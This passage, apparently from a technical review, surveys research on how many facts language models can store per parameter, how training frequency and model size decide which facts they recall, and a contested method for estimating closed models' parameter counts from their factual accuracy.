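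Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, tried that with the same kind of biographies. They compared each low-precision model with a 16-bit model of the same size, and calculated how much of its capacity the low-precision model kept:

| Precision in training | 2.5 million parameters | 10 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 98% | 94% | 93% | 75% |
| 4-bit | 89% | 69% | 58% | 32% |
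| 3-bit | 66% | 47% | 32% | 50% |
| Ternary (three possible values) | 36% | 24% | 9% | 6% |

At most sizes, 4-bit training kept more than the 35% or so that survived Allen-Zhu and Li's rounding. The larger ternary models stored much more earlier in training, then lost most of it as the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, fell through a particular range, so the ternary results don't reflect a storage limit. Keeping the rate high until the last tenth of training raised capacity 2.7 times at 25 million parameters and 4.3 times at 50 million.

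Rounding seems to do less damage to real models. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) compared existing models with their 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The rounded versions generally recalled fewer facts, especially for smaller models, but no loss was severe enough to rule the method out, and a few versions improved. Rounding may have done more damage in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments because they had filled their models to the limit, leaving no spare capacity to offset rounding errors.

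Low-precision training can also slow the learning of facts while only slightly raising the average prediction loss, which developers usually check. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained otherwise identical models with 16-bit arithmetic and with an emulation of Nvidia's 4-bit format. The 4-bit models needed 1.32 times as many exposures to recall the same share of facts, and 1.52 times as many when the biographies were scattered through web text. Their average loss was only 0.5% and 2% higher, respectively, because frequent facts dominate that average and both kinds of model learn them easily.

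### Why another method gives 3.6 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. To measure this for any text, they had to separate memorisation from generalisation. A model that correctly completes "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have memorised that line or be able to calculate the answer.

Their method treats a model as a tool for compressing text. The more probable a model considers a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode, and the exact number is −log₂ of the probability. A reference model supplies the general patterns that any good model would learn. The amount memorised is then

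(bits to encode the text with the reference model alone) − (bits with both models available).

When both models are available, the encoding uses whichever gives the text a higher probability. If the reference model can already predict the answer to the sum, the other model can shorten the encoding only slightly, so the answer hardly counts as memorised.

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues ruled out generalisation by training models on random tokens, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each equally likely to be any of 2,048 options, so a sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of sequences, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences. Switching from 16-bit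 to 32-bit parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used for storage.

Once a model trained on real text was full, by contrast, it memorised less about individual passages and began to learn patterns that apply to many of them.

Allen-Zhu and Li's lower figure of 2 bits came from 16-bit models before any rounding. This rules out Morris and colleagues' explanation that the figure is lower because it was estimated "via quantization", meaning rounding. The difference in data could explain it. Every token of a random sequence counts towards the total, whereas the biographies also require a model to learn English sentences, which don't count. Training length could also explain it. Each of Morris and colleagues' runs processed about 2 billion sequences, enough to show a set of 16,000 sequences more than 100,000 times.

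### How many parameters for all of Wikidata

Lu and colleagues counted whole facts. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn while still getting at least 95% of them right. In models of up to 500 million parameters, this number grew in a straight line with size. It also grew with the number of passes over the data, E, but with diminishing returns:

C(E) = C* − α e^(−βE),

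where C* is the most the model could ever hold, and α and β are constants. With fewer than 35 passes, the models could hardly memorise anything accurately. Capacity levelled off at about 1,000 passes.

They then repeated the experiment with facts from Wikidata and extrapolated from the results. They estimated that memorising all of Wikidata's roughly 15 billion triples would take 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data, and concluded that storing all public facts in a model was close to implausible. Size is no longer the obstacle it was in 2024, since the open-weight models Li tested go up to 1,600 billion parameters, but 100 passes would still be very expensive.

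The estimate is also an extrapolation to a model about 2,000 times larger than any that Lu and colleagues trained. Allen-Zhu and Li also extrapolated, with a far more optimistic result. They estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks combined. This relies on a guess that the 20.5 billion words in those sources contain fewer than 14 billion bits, or less than 0.7 bits per word.

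The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Lu and colleagues' figure implies 67 parameters per triple, which could hold 133 bits at 2 bits per parameter, but picking one object out of 100 million takes only 27 bits. Some of the gap comes from training, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached only half their full capacity with 100 exposures. Some comes from the 95% rule, which excludes partly learned facts. Both extrapolations give a rough order of magnitude at best.

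### Estimates from 2026

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argued that earlier researchers, including Lu and colleagues, had trained their models too briefly and tuned too few settings. They showed their models each fact up to 40,000 times and looked for the smallest one-layer model that got every fact right. The number of facts a model could hold grew exponentially with its width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token.

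That result is consistent with the figure of 2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues gave every entity its own token, and a model's embedding table has a row of parameters for each token. More facts meant more entities, so the table grew. For 49,920 facts, the smallest model had 4,617 parameters outside the table and about 316,000 inside it. The facts contained around 700,000 bits, which is 2.2 bits per parameter when the table is included.

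Two other results show how much the figure depends on the set-up. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of an existing model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach but used random labels.

| Source | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
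| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, larger datasets | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random tokens, in an adapter | At least 2.00 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 to 0.83 |

Basareh and colleagues' result makes the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter harder to explain, because they trained for a very long time on triples, with no English sentences, and still got about 2 bits. However, they required perfect recall of every fact, while Morris and colleagues also counted sequences that a model had only partly learned. For facts, 2 bits per parameter after long training is the better-supported figure.

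### From bits to facts

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. If a founding year takes 9 bits, that is enough for nearly 1.6 billion of them. Real models of that size store far less.

Much of a model's capacity goes to things other than facts. Li divides a model's parameters between facts, skills such as reasoning, and language itself. Lu and colleagues found that a model trained on facts and on classifying Amazon reviews at the same time memorised fewer facts than a model trained on the facts alone.

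Models also store the same information more than once. In Lu and colleagues' tests, learning a fact forwards and backwards took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts, which fits the trouble models have with reverse questions. Facts that a model could have worked out from others, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes, also took about as much capacity as unrelated facts. Closely related details, such as a company's type and its type code, did share capacity. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) presented models with the same 15,000 invented people both as biographies and as questions and answers, and the two versions competed for capacity.

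Later training can erase facts a model has already stored. When Lu and colleagues trained a model only on book authors, it learned who wrote 76% of the books in its training data. When they instead trained it on authors first and then on company longitudes, it got none of the authors right.

The number of bits a model has learned also isn't proportional to the number of questions it answers correctly. A model that can place a founding year in the right decade, but no closer, has learned 5.6 of the 9 bits but will still get the year wrong nine times out of ten.

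However, real founding years cluster in recent centuries, so a typical one takes less than 9 bits to encode. If nearly all of them fell within the same 100 years, each would take 6.6 bits.

Suppose that half of the 7 billion parameters store facts, that each of these holds 1 bit, as after 100 exposures, and that the model stores every fact twice. The fraction of parameters and the number of copies are made-up values. The model then has 3.5 billion bits for facts, and the two copies of each founding year take up 18 bits, so it can hold about 194 million founding years. That is an eighth of the original answer, and it still assumes that each year appears 100 times in the training text, which is unlikely for most organisations.

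## Which facts are learned: frequency and model size together

Real training text repeats some facts millions of times but states most facts only rarely, so which facts a model learns depends on their frequency as well as the model's capacity. How often a fact must appear to be learned depends on the model's size.

### The long tail

Researchers call the very many facts that each appear only rarely in training text the long tail. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of the subject, describe web text as following steep power laws. The best known of these is Zipf's law. Rank concepts by how often they appear, and the frequency of the concept at rank k is proportional to

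k^(−a),

where a is usually a little above 1. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated a at 1.23 from 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works. At that rate, the 1,000th most common concept appears about 4,900 times less often than the most common one. The decline was even steeper among niche topics, where a reached 3 or 4.

### Counting the documents behind each fact

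Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each quiz question. They treated a document as relevant if it mentions both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. To find these mentions, they ran software over 2.1 terabytes of text to identify people, places and things, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. The count is rough. When they checked one relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

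Even so, the count predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. For rare facts, whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy was not related to the number of documents that mentioned the subject or to the number that mentioned the answer.

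People who had the supporting text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of frequency directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web collection, then trained a second one after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few.

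BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Kandpal and colleagues extended that line to estimate how large a model would need to be to match people. They give about 10¹⁵ parameters in their introduction and more than 10¹⁸ in their detailed analysis. Even the lower figure is about 600 times the size of the largest open-weight model that Li tested. Kandpal and colleagues didn't expect more text to help much either, because the same facts were rare in all five collections they examined.

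Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic about size in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They wrote the 14,000 PopQA questions from Wikidata and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored only 19%. Larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. Some correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's or place's name can suggest the country, and accuracy on questions about countries showed no link with popularity. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models can learn facts about less popular subjects, but that models of any practical size would learn few of the facts in the long tail.

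Later work confirmed the effect of frequency in models whose training text is public. In *NanoKnow*, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined six stages of a single training run and found that the link between frequency and recall appeared early and grew stronger.

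### How a model gains and loses a fact

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learns individual facts. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and inserted invented passages, such as one about the fortieth government of Mars. In one version of the experiment, each passage appeared ten times, once every 100 training steps. (In each step, the training algorithm processes a batch of text and adjusts the parameters once.) After each appearance, the model gave the right words a higher probability, then lost part of the gain as it trained on other text. The model learned the fact as the remaining gains added up.

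If R(t) is the share of the gain that remains t steps after the last appearance, then

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ c × log(t₂ / t₁),

where c is a constant that measures the speed of forgetting. The model therefore loses the same amount each time t doubles, until nothing is left. If a fact doesn't reappear before then, the model has to start again from nothing. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap a fact can survive its learnability threshold, and suggest that a model never learns facts with longer gaps, however long training continues. This would explain the poor results in the long tail, but they extrapolated the point of total loss from the curve, and they expect the real threshold to differ between types of fact.

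The 7-billion-parameter version gained more from each appearance than the 1-billion-parameter version. Versions that had already trained on more text gained no more than earlier ones, so more training does not make a model learn facts faster. Repeating a passage word for word produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, but the model lost those gains faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods had reached a similar level. Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the estimated threshold dozens of times shorter.

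Common facts can also help a model learn rare ones. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's. The model soon learned which birthplaces were common overall, but then for a long time learned nothing about who was born where. During this plateau, its attention layers were learning to attend to the person's name when predicting a detail. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one already past this stage, the plateau disappeared.

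The plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. It was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, although the model then took longer to learn about the rest. Training on a small group first and then on everyone reduced this trade-off, and the model learned more facts in total.

Later training erased many stored facts, as in Lu and colleagues' tests. This forgetting occurred within a few hundred steps of training on new people, before the model had learned much about them. The attention patterns hardly changed, so Zucchet and colleagues concluded that the new facts were overwriting old ones in the feed-forward layers. Mixing in some of the original biographies limited the forgetting but did not prevent it.

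### A minimum frequency for each model size

A model can train on a fact thousands of times and still not learn it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mix of ordinary web text and biographies of 320,000 invented people. The model learned almost nothing about these people when the biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. At 20%, it still knew almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each biography. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached their capacity with 1,000 exposures, but they were not also learning from web text.

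Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity, and training fills it with whatever reduces the average prediction error most. A fact that makes up a tiny share of the text reduces that error very little, so a small model's capacity goes to more valuable patterns instead. A larger model has room for those patterns and some rarer facts. The theory predicts that the minimum frequency at which a fact is learned falls as a power of model size, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this for both the invented biographies and real facts from Wikipedia.

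A developer can therefore sometimes teach a model more facts by removing some from the training data. Dropping a random part of the biographies makes the rest more frequent, which can raise them above the minimum frequency for learning. Rewriting the facts more compactly has the same effect, because the same amount of text can then state each fact more often.

The jumps in these experiments were sudden because all the biographies were equally frequent. Real facts appear at every frequency, so as models get larger, they should reach the minimum size needed to learn a few more facts at a time, and accuracy should rise smoothly.

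### Predicting recall from size and frequency

*Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) combined size and frequency in one score. The researchers spent $560,000 training three models on text they could search, then tested them and a fourth, smaller model on 12,468 facts. For each fact they calculated

I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log [P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))],

where P(s, o) is the share of paragraphs that contain both the subject and the object, and P(s) and P(o) are the shares that contain each one. Dividing by P(s) and P(o) lowers the score of names that appear in many other contexts. The researchers' example is that models find it harder to recall where Apple has its headquarters than where Nvidia does.

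They then took the logarithm, rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1, and raised it to the power 1 + 1/Φ, where Φ is the model's size in billions of parameters. A fact with a rescaled value of 0.5 gets a final score of 0.27 for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 0.47 for one with 13 billion. Within each of the four models, this score explained 84% to 86% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 68% to 75% for a plain count of how often subject and object appear together. However, calculating the score requires the training text, which most developers keep private.

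Smith and colleagues used S, the number of works on a topic in OpenAlex, as a public proxy for how much training text covers that topic. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "health" and "energy" down to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". The models produced 8,913 references, and the tool SourceVerify compared each one with scholarly databases. Correct details, such as the title, authors and year, raised a reference's score, and contradicted details lowered it. Smith and colleagues then multiplied this score by a relevance score from another language model to give each reference a quality between 0 and 1.

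They explain the results in terms of signal and noise. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the concepts have to overlap. With N dimensions available for facts, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, and retrieving one concept also brings up faint traces of others. The model recalls a concept if its signal is stronger than this noise:

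f^b > 1/√N,

where f is how often the concept appears in training and b is a constant. More parameters mean more dimensions and less noise, and more frequent mentions mean a stronger signal. If N grows as a power of the number of parameters P, and f as a power of S, the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio is a weighted sum of log P and log S. A logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns that sum into a score between 0 and 1.

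Smith and colleagues fitted the weights to 16 dense models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P must be in billions of parameters, because with the raw parameter count the formula would predict almost perfect references from every model. The fit explains about 60% of the variation between combinations of model and topic (R² = 0.599). Model size alone explains 42%, and S adds another 18 percentage points.

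According to these weights, a tenfold increase in parameters raises quality as much as a 1,650-fold increase in the number of works on a topic. A model with 70 billion parameters should reach a quality of 0.5 on topics with about 220,000 works, slightly fewer than environmental science has. A model with 405 billion parameters should reach the same quality on topics with about 800 works, about as many as mini-grid electrification has.

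### The formula applied to a larger model

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, has 1,600 billion parameters. For climate change, the sum is 1.48 × 3.20 + 0.46 × 6.09 − 5.19, or about 2.35, and σ(2.35) is 0.91.

| Topic | Works in OpenAlex | Predicted quality | Observed quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

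This is a demanding test because DeepSeek V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, was not used in the fit, and is four times as large as the largest model that was used. The formula predicted performance well on the common topic but overestimated it on the rare one, though each observed value comes from at most ten references.

According to the published coefficients, a model would need about 33 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rare topic. Smith and colleagues put it at about 50 trillion. Rounding could only move the first figure to between about 32 and 35 trillion, so it doesn't explain the difference. Both figures are more than 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and both hold only if the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

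The errors differed along the curve. At the bottom, models filled in a template. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. In the middle, models often named a real paper but got some of its details wrong. Gains flattened at the top, where GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85.

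Citation counts allow a check that doesn't depend on comparing topics. If frequency determines recall, small models should know only the most cited papers, and larger ones should also know less cited ones. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The same trend appeared across the ten models that produced enough real papers to compare. Larger models recall more of the rarer facts, a pattern Mallen and colleagues had found little sign of.

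### How far to trust the formula

The study covers only one kind of fact, in English. References follow a standard format and may be unusually common in training text, so the coefficients probably don't apply to other kinds of facts, such as birthplaces or drug doses.

S is also an imperfect measure of frequency, because a topic with more works has more facts to learn as well as more text about each one. A model asked about climate change can name the ten papers it has learned best out of more than a million, whereas OpenAlex lists only 32 works on preventing rural school dropout. Some of the apparent effect of frequency may come from models having more works to draw on.

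The study is correlational because Smith and colleagues could not change how often a topic appeared in any model's training text. The causal evidence comes from experiments in which Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents and Gu and colleagues set the frequencies themselves. Those experiments support the claim that both size and frequency matter, but not the particular coefficients. Smith and colleagues also say that their theory is consistent with the curve but that other theories could produce it too.

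The formula leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained, and some of that comes from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B, with thinking turned off, scored 0.05, although the formula makes the same predictions for both. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing topics within one model than for predicting a new model's score.

Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. His co-authors checked the tool against human reviewers and excluded his ratings. The tool agreed with the reviewers 94.4% of the time. In all 17 disagreements, it had failed to confirm a real paper, so its errors would make models look slightly worse than they are.

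### What else predicts whether a model knows something

The number of works on a topic is a poor predictor of whether models know a particular person or fact within it. Li looked for better predictors by comparing the answers of 140 models with public data. For each of 345 computer scientists, the models had to name the person's subfield and one related paper, system, institution or co-author. Citations and a related index together explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models succeeded. Researchers with few citations nearly always had low recognition, but so did some who were highly cited. For example, only 18% of models recognised Dan Suciu, who has 24,000 citations.

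Creating well-known work with its own name made more difference. All of the models recognised Tri Dao, who had about 3,000 citations but created FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up language models. Researchers associated with a very popular software tool or with a dedicated Wikipedia page had recognition rates of at least 86%, whatever their citation count. Li attributes this to tutorials, documentation and blog posts, which keep repeating the names of such tools and their creators, while a paper's authors are named mainly in bibliographies.

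After controlling for citations, Li also found that models recognised 44.6% of researchers with unusual names but only 22.6% of those with common East Asian names. Citation errors may exaggerate this gap by making people with common names look more prominent than they are. When Li checked four highly cited researchers whom models rarely recognised, three had been credited with the citations of someone else with the same name.

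Page views were the best predictor of recognition for places, institutions and other entities, with a correlation of 0.77 on 78 questions. Once Li controlled for page views, the number of languages in which Wikipedia covers the entity added no predictive power. This supports Mallen and colleagues' use of page views to measure popularity.

But a popular entity isn't equally well known in every respect. Li compared questions that ask for an entity's name with questions that ask when it was founded or opened:

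| Wikipedia language editions | Correct on name | Correct on year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 30% | 26% | 4 points |
| 6 to 15 | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% | 26 points |

Text about a famous bridge nearly always includes its name but seldom its opening date. The last row covers only 39 questions, so the fall in the score for years may be chance, but the gap in that row is too large to dismiss. Li concludes that recall depends on "effective mention frequency", the number of documents that state the fact and connect it with the right name. Li didn't count those documents, but the idea fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that mentions of the subject alone don't predict recall of rare facts.

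It also helps explain why some types of fact are easier for models to learn than others. Models knew the founding years of journals 20 points more often than the journals' prominence would suggest, and those of towns and other places 31 points less often. Li attributes this to where the dates appear. Bibliographies are full of journal names and publication years, while a town's founding date usually appears only in the history section of its Wikipedia page.

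## Why facts do not compress, and what they reveal about model size

Larger models recall rarer facts, so we should be able to estimate a model's size from the facts it knows. Most leading AI companies keep their models' parameter counts secret, and Li wrote a set of questions to estimate them. The method works only if models of the same size know roughly the same number of facts, regardless of when they came out. On many other tests, newer models do much better than older ones of the same size.

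### Skills and facts

A model that has learned a skill such as multiplication can answer an unlimited number of questions, and better training might fit that skill into fewer parameters. Arbitrary facts can't be compressed this way. Knowing when a thousand museums opened hardly helps predict when another did, so each date takes up its own bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the number of facts a model knows sets a minimum for its parameter count.

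This sets a minimum size, but models of the same size may know different numbers of facts. Real models store far fewer facts than their parameters could hold, so better training text could add more. Li also points out that when skills take up fewer parameters, more are left for facts. Finding out whether newer models actually store more facts per parameter requires experiments.

### The Densing Law

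Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly models were improving for their size. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂ / N,

where N is its actual number of parameters and N̂ is the number a reference model would need to get the same score. A model with 3 billion parameters that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. To find N̂, they trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve relating size to how well a model predicts the correct answers. They then used existing open models to convert that prediction error into a test score.

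Across 29 open models, the highest density at time t, in days, followed

ln ρ_max = At + B,

with A at about 0.007. Density therefore doubles every ln 2 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B, which had come out four months earlier, with about a third of the parameters. Some of the growth may come from longer training, because the calculation assumes a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, and a newer model that trained on more text would count as denser.

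Four of the five tests that Xiao and colleagues used cover reasoning, mathematics and programming. The fifth, MMLU, has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, which require both reasoning and knowledge. Li predicted that the law would fail on questions that test only facts.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven difficulty tiers. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, but about 82% of the questions it produced belonged in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li asked for. Li therefore took 557 questions from Wikidata and 345 from databases of computer scientists. The other 97 were written by hand or came from earlier versions of the test.

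Six landmark models determine the tiers. A question belongs to the tier of the weakest landmark that answers it correctly, or to tier 7 if none does. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker landmark answered them correctly but a stronger one did not, which suggests that the questions were ambiguous.

| Tier | Landmark | Example question, shortened | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.5 |
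|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? | 97% | 100% |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? | 96% | 100% |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | When was the Battle of Hastings? | 51% | 99% |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | What is Peter Druschel's field of computer science? | 26% | 96% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? | 3% | 95% |
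| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unknown) | What is Jeffrey Helt's field of computer science? | 1% | 67% |
| 7 | None | Which country is Tadekho Hill in? | 1% | 20% |

The last two columns show how many of each tier's questions two models answered correctly. A model's overall accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores, and a false answer lowers it no more than an abstention does. On questions about researchers, a model gets half credit for giving the right field without supporting detail. Li later removed 89 questions, nearly all because of ambiguous names.

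### How accuracy grows with size

Li fitted a line to the results of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1,600 billion parameters:

A = 0.159 log₁₀ N + 0.242,

where A is accuracy and N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points, and size explains 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910).

The line is straight partly because of how Li chose the questions. Accuracy within a tier follows an S-shaped curve, which rises fastest near the size where models begin to know the answers. The landmarks spread these curves over sizes from half a billion parameters to more than a trillion, and the average of the curves is nearly straight. A different set of questions would give a different slope. Li also left out models that abstained too often or that post-training had damaged, so the fit looks better than it would for models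 in general.

For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in accuracy, while active parameters, the ones a model uses for any one token, explain 41%. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that idle experts store facts too.

Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan re-analyzed the first version of Li's paper in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), and they object that this comparison exaggerates the difference. Most of the active parameter counts lie between about 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range automatically lowers R². They prefer to compare the typical error of the size estimates, which in the first version was a factor of 1.69 for active parameters and 1.49 for total parameters. However, that measure has the opposite bias, because sizes within a narrow range are easier to guess. Total parameters do better on both measures,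 but neither reliably shows by how much.

### Whether newer models know more for their size

To test the Densing Law on facts, Li added release dates to the fit:

A = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months.

If density doubles every 3.5 months, the figure Li uses, a new model should do as well as one that is 3.5 months older and has twice as many parameters. Doubling the parameter count N adds 0.30 to log₁₀ N. The test used 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and β₁ was 0.149 before Li added their release dates. The law therefore predicts a gain of 0.149 × 0.30, or about 0.045, every 3.5 months, which is 0.0129 a month.

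The measured gain was 0.0013 a month (95% confidence interval −0.0004 to 0.0033), which was not distinguishable from zero. At a fixed model size, the law predicts a gain of about 15 percentage points over a year, but Li found less than 2. Sturgeon and Chan repeated the test on the first version's data, controlling for company and model family, excluding thinking models, and excluding the landmarks. The monthly change always stayed within 0.004 of zero.

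Knowledge per parameter may still be improving slowly, since the top of Li's confidence interval would mean that it doubles about every 14 months. Li also tracked the average model, while Xiao and colleagues tracked the best model at each date. Sturgeon and Chan accept Li's result but reject the claim that it falsifies the Densing Law, because the law was never intended to cover recall of facts.

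Li then compared the new questions with established tests, using scores that the models' developers had published:

| Test | Models | R² with size | R² for Li's questions, same models | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 |

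GPQA Diamond, which depends most on reasoning, improved fastest. At that rate, a model released a year later would score 24 points higher with the same number of parameters. SimpleQA, which tests only facts, hardly improved. This is independent support for Li's argument because OpenAI didn't write SimpleQA to track model size, but it comes from only ten models. The R² comparison is weaker evidence because Li sorted the new questions into tiers by the model sizes that could answer them.

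If Li is right, better training at a fixed size can't explain much of the steep rise in the best AA-Omniscience accuracy since November 2025. Larger models and fewer abstentions are more likely causes, but the companies haven't published the model sizes needed to check.

### From accuracy to an estimated size

Solving Li's formula for N gives an estimate for a model of unknown size:

N̂ = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159).

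GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so the exponent is 0.584 / 0.159 = 3.67, and the estimate is about 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion. Because accuracy is in the exponent, one more percentage point multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.01 / 0.159) = 1.16.

Li tested the method by leaving out one open model at a time, refitting the line and estimating the missing model's size. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third to about three times the estimate, which corresponds to only 8 percentage points of accuracy in either direction.

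The method fails badly on some models of known size. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1,600 billion parameters. With thinking, it scored 77.3%, which the formula converts to an estimate of 2,200 billion. Without thinking, it scored 60.1%, and the estimate falls to 181 billion. For Hermes 3 405B, a version of Llama with different post-training, the formula estimates only 22 billion. Thinking usually helps much less than it did for DeepSeek, raising scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 models.

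The largest closed models pose a further problem because their estimated sizes fall outside the range of the data. The upper end of the fitted line depends on only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi models, at about 1 trillion parameters. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is nearly three times the size of the largest model in the fit. If GPT-5.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, a line fitted only to such models would give an estimate of 5.5 trillion parameters instead.

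### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly on Twitter. In that version, Li subtracted a point for each false answer, so a model that guessed often could score below zero on the hard tiers. The paper said that Li had left such scores negative, but when Sturgeon and Chan reran the code, they found that it raised every negative tier score to zero.

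This floor mainly helped small models, which guess more often. It raised the average score of models with fewer than 1 billion parameters from about −0.39 to about 0.05, but for models above 500 billion the average rose only from 0.51 to 0.57. The floor therefore made the line much flatter, so each extra point of accuracy implied a larger increase in size. One point raised the size estimate by about 17% with the floor, compared with about 9% without it.

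Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Most were about researchers who shared a name with another researcher. One Wikidata question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. The answer key gave Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, although his most cited and most recent work is on databases. This mismatch may partly explain why so few models seemed to recognise him.

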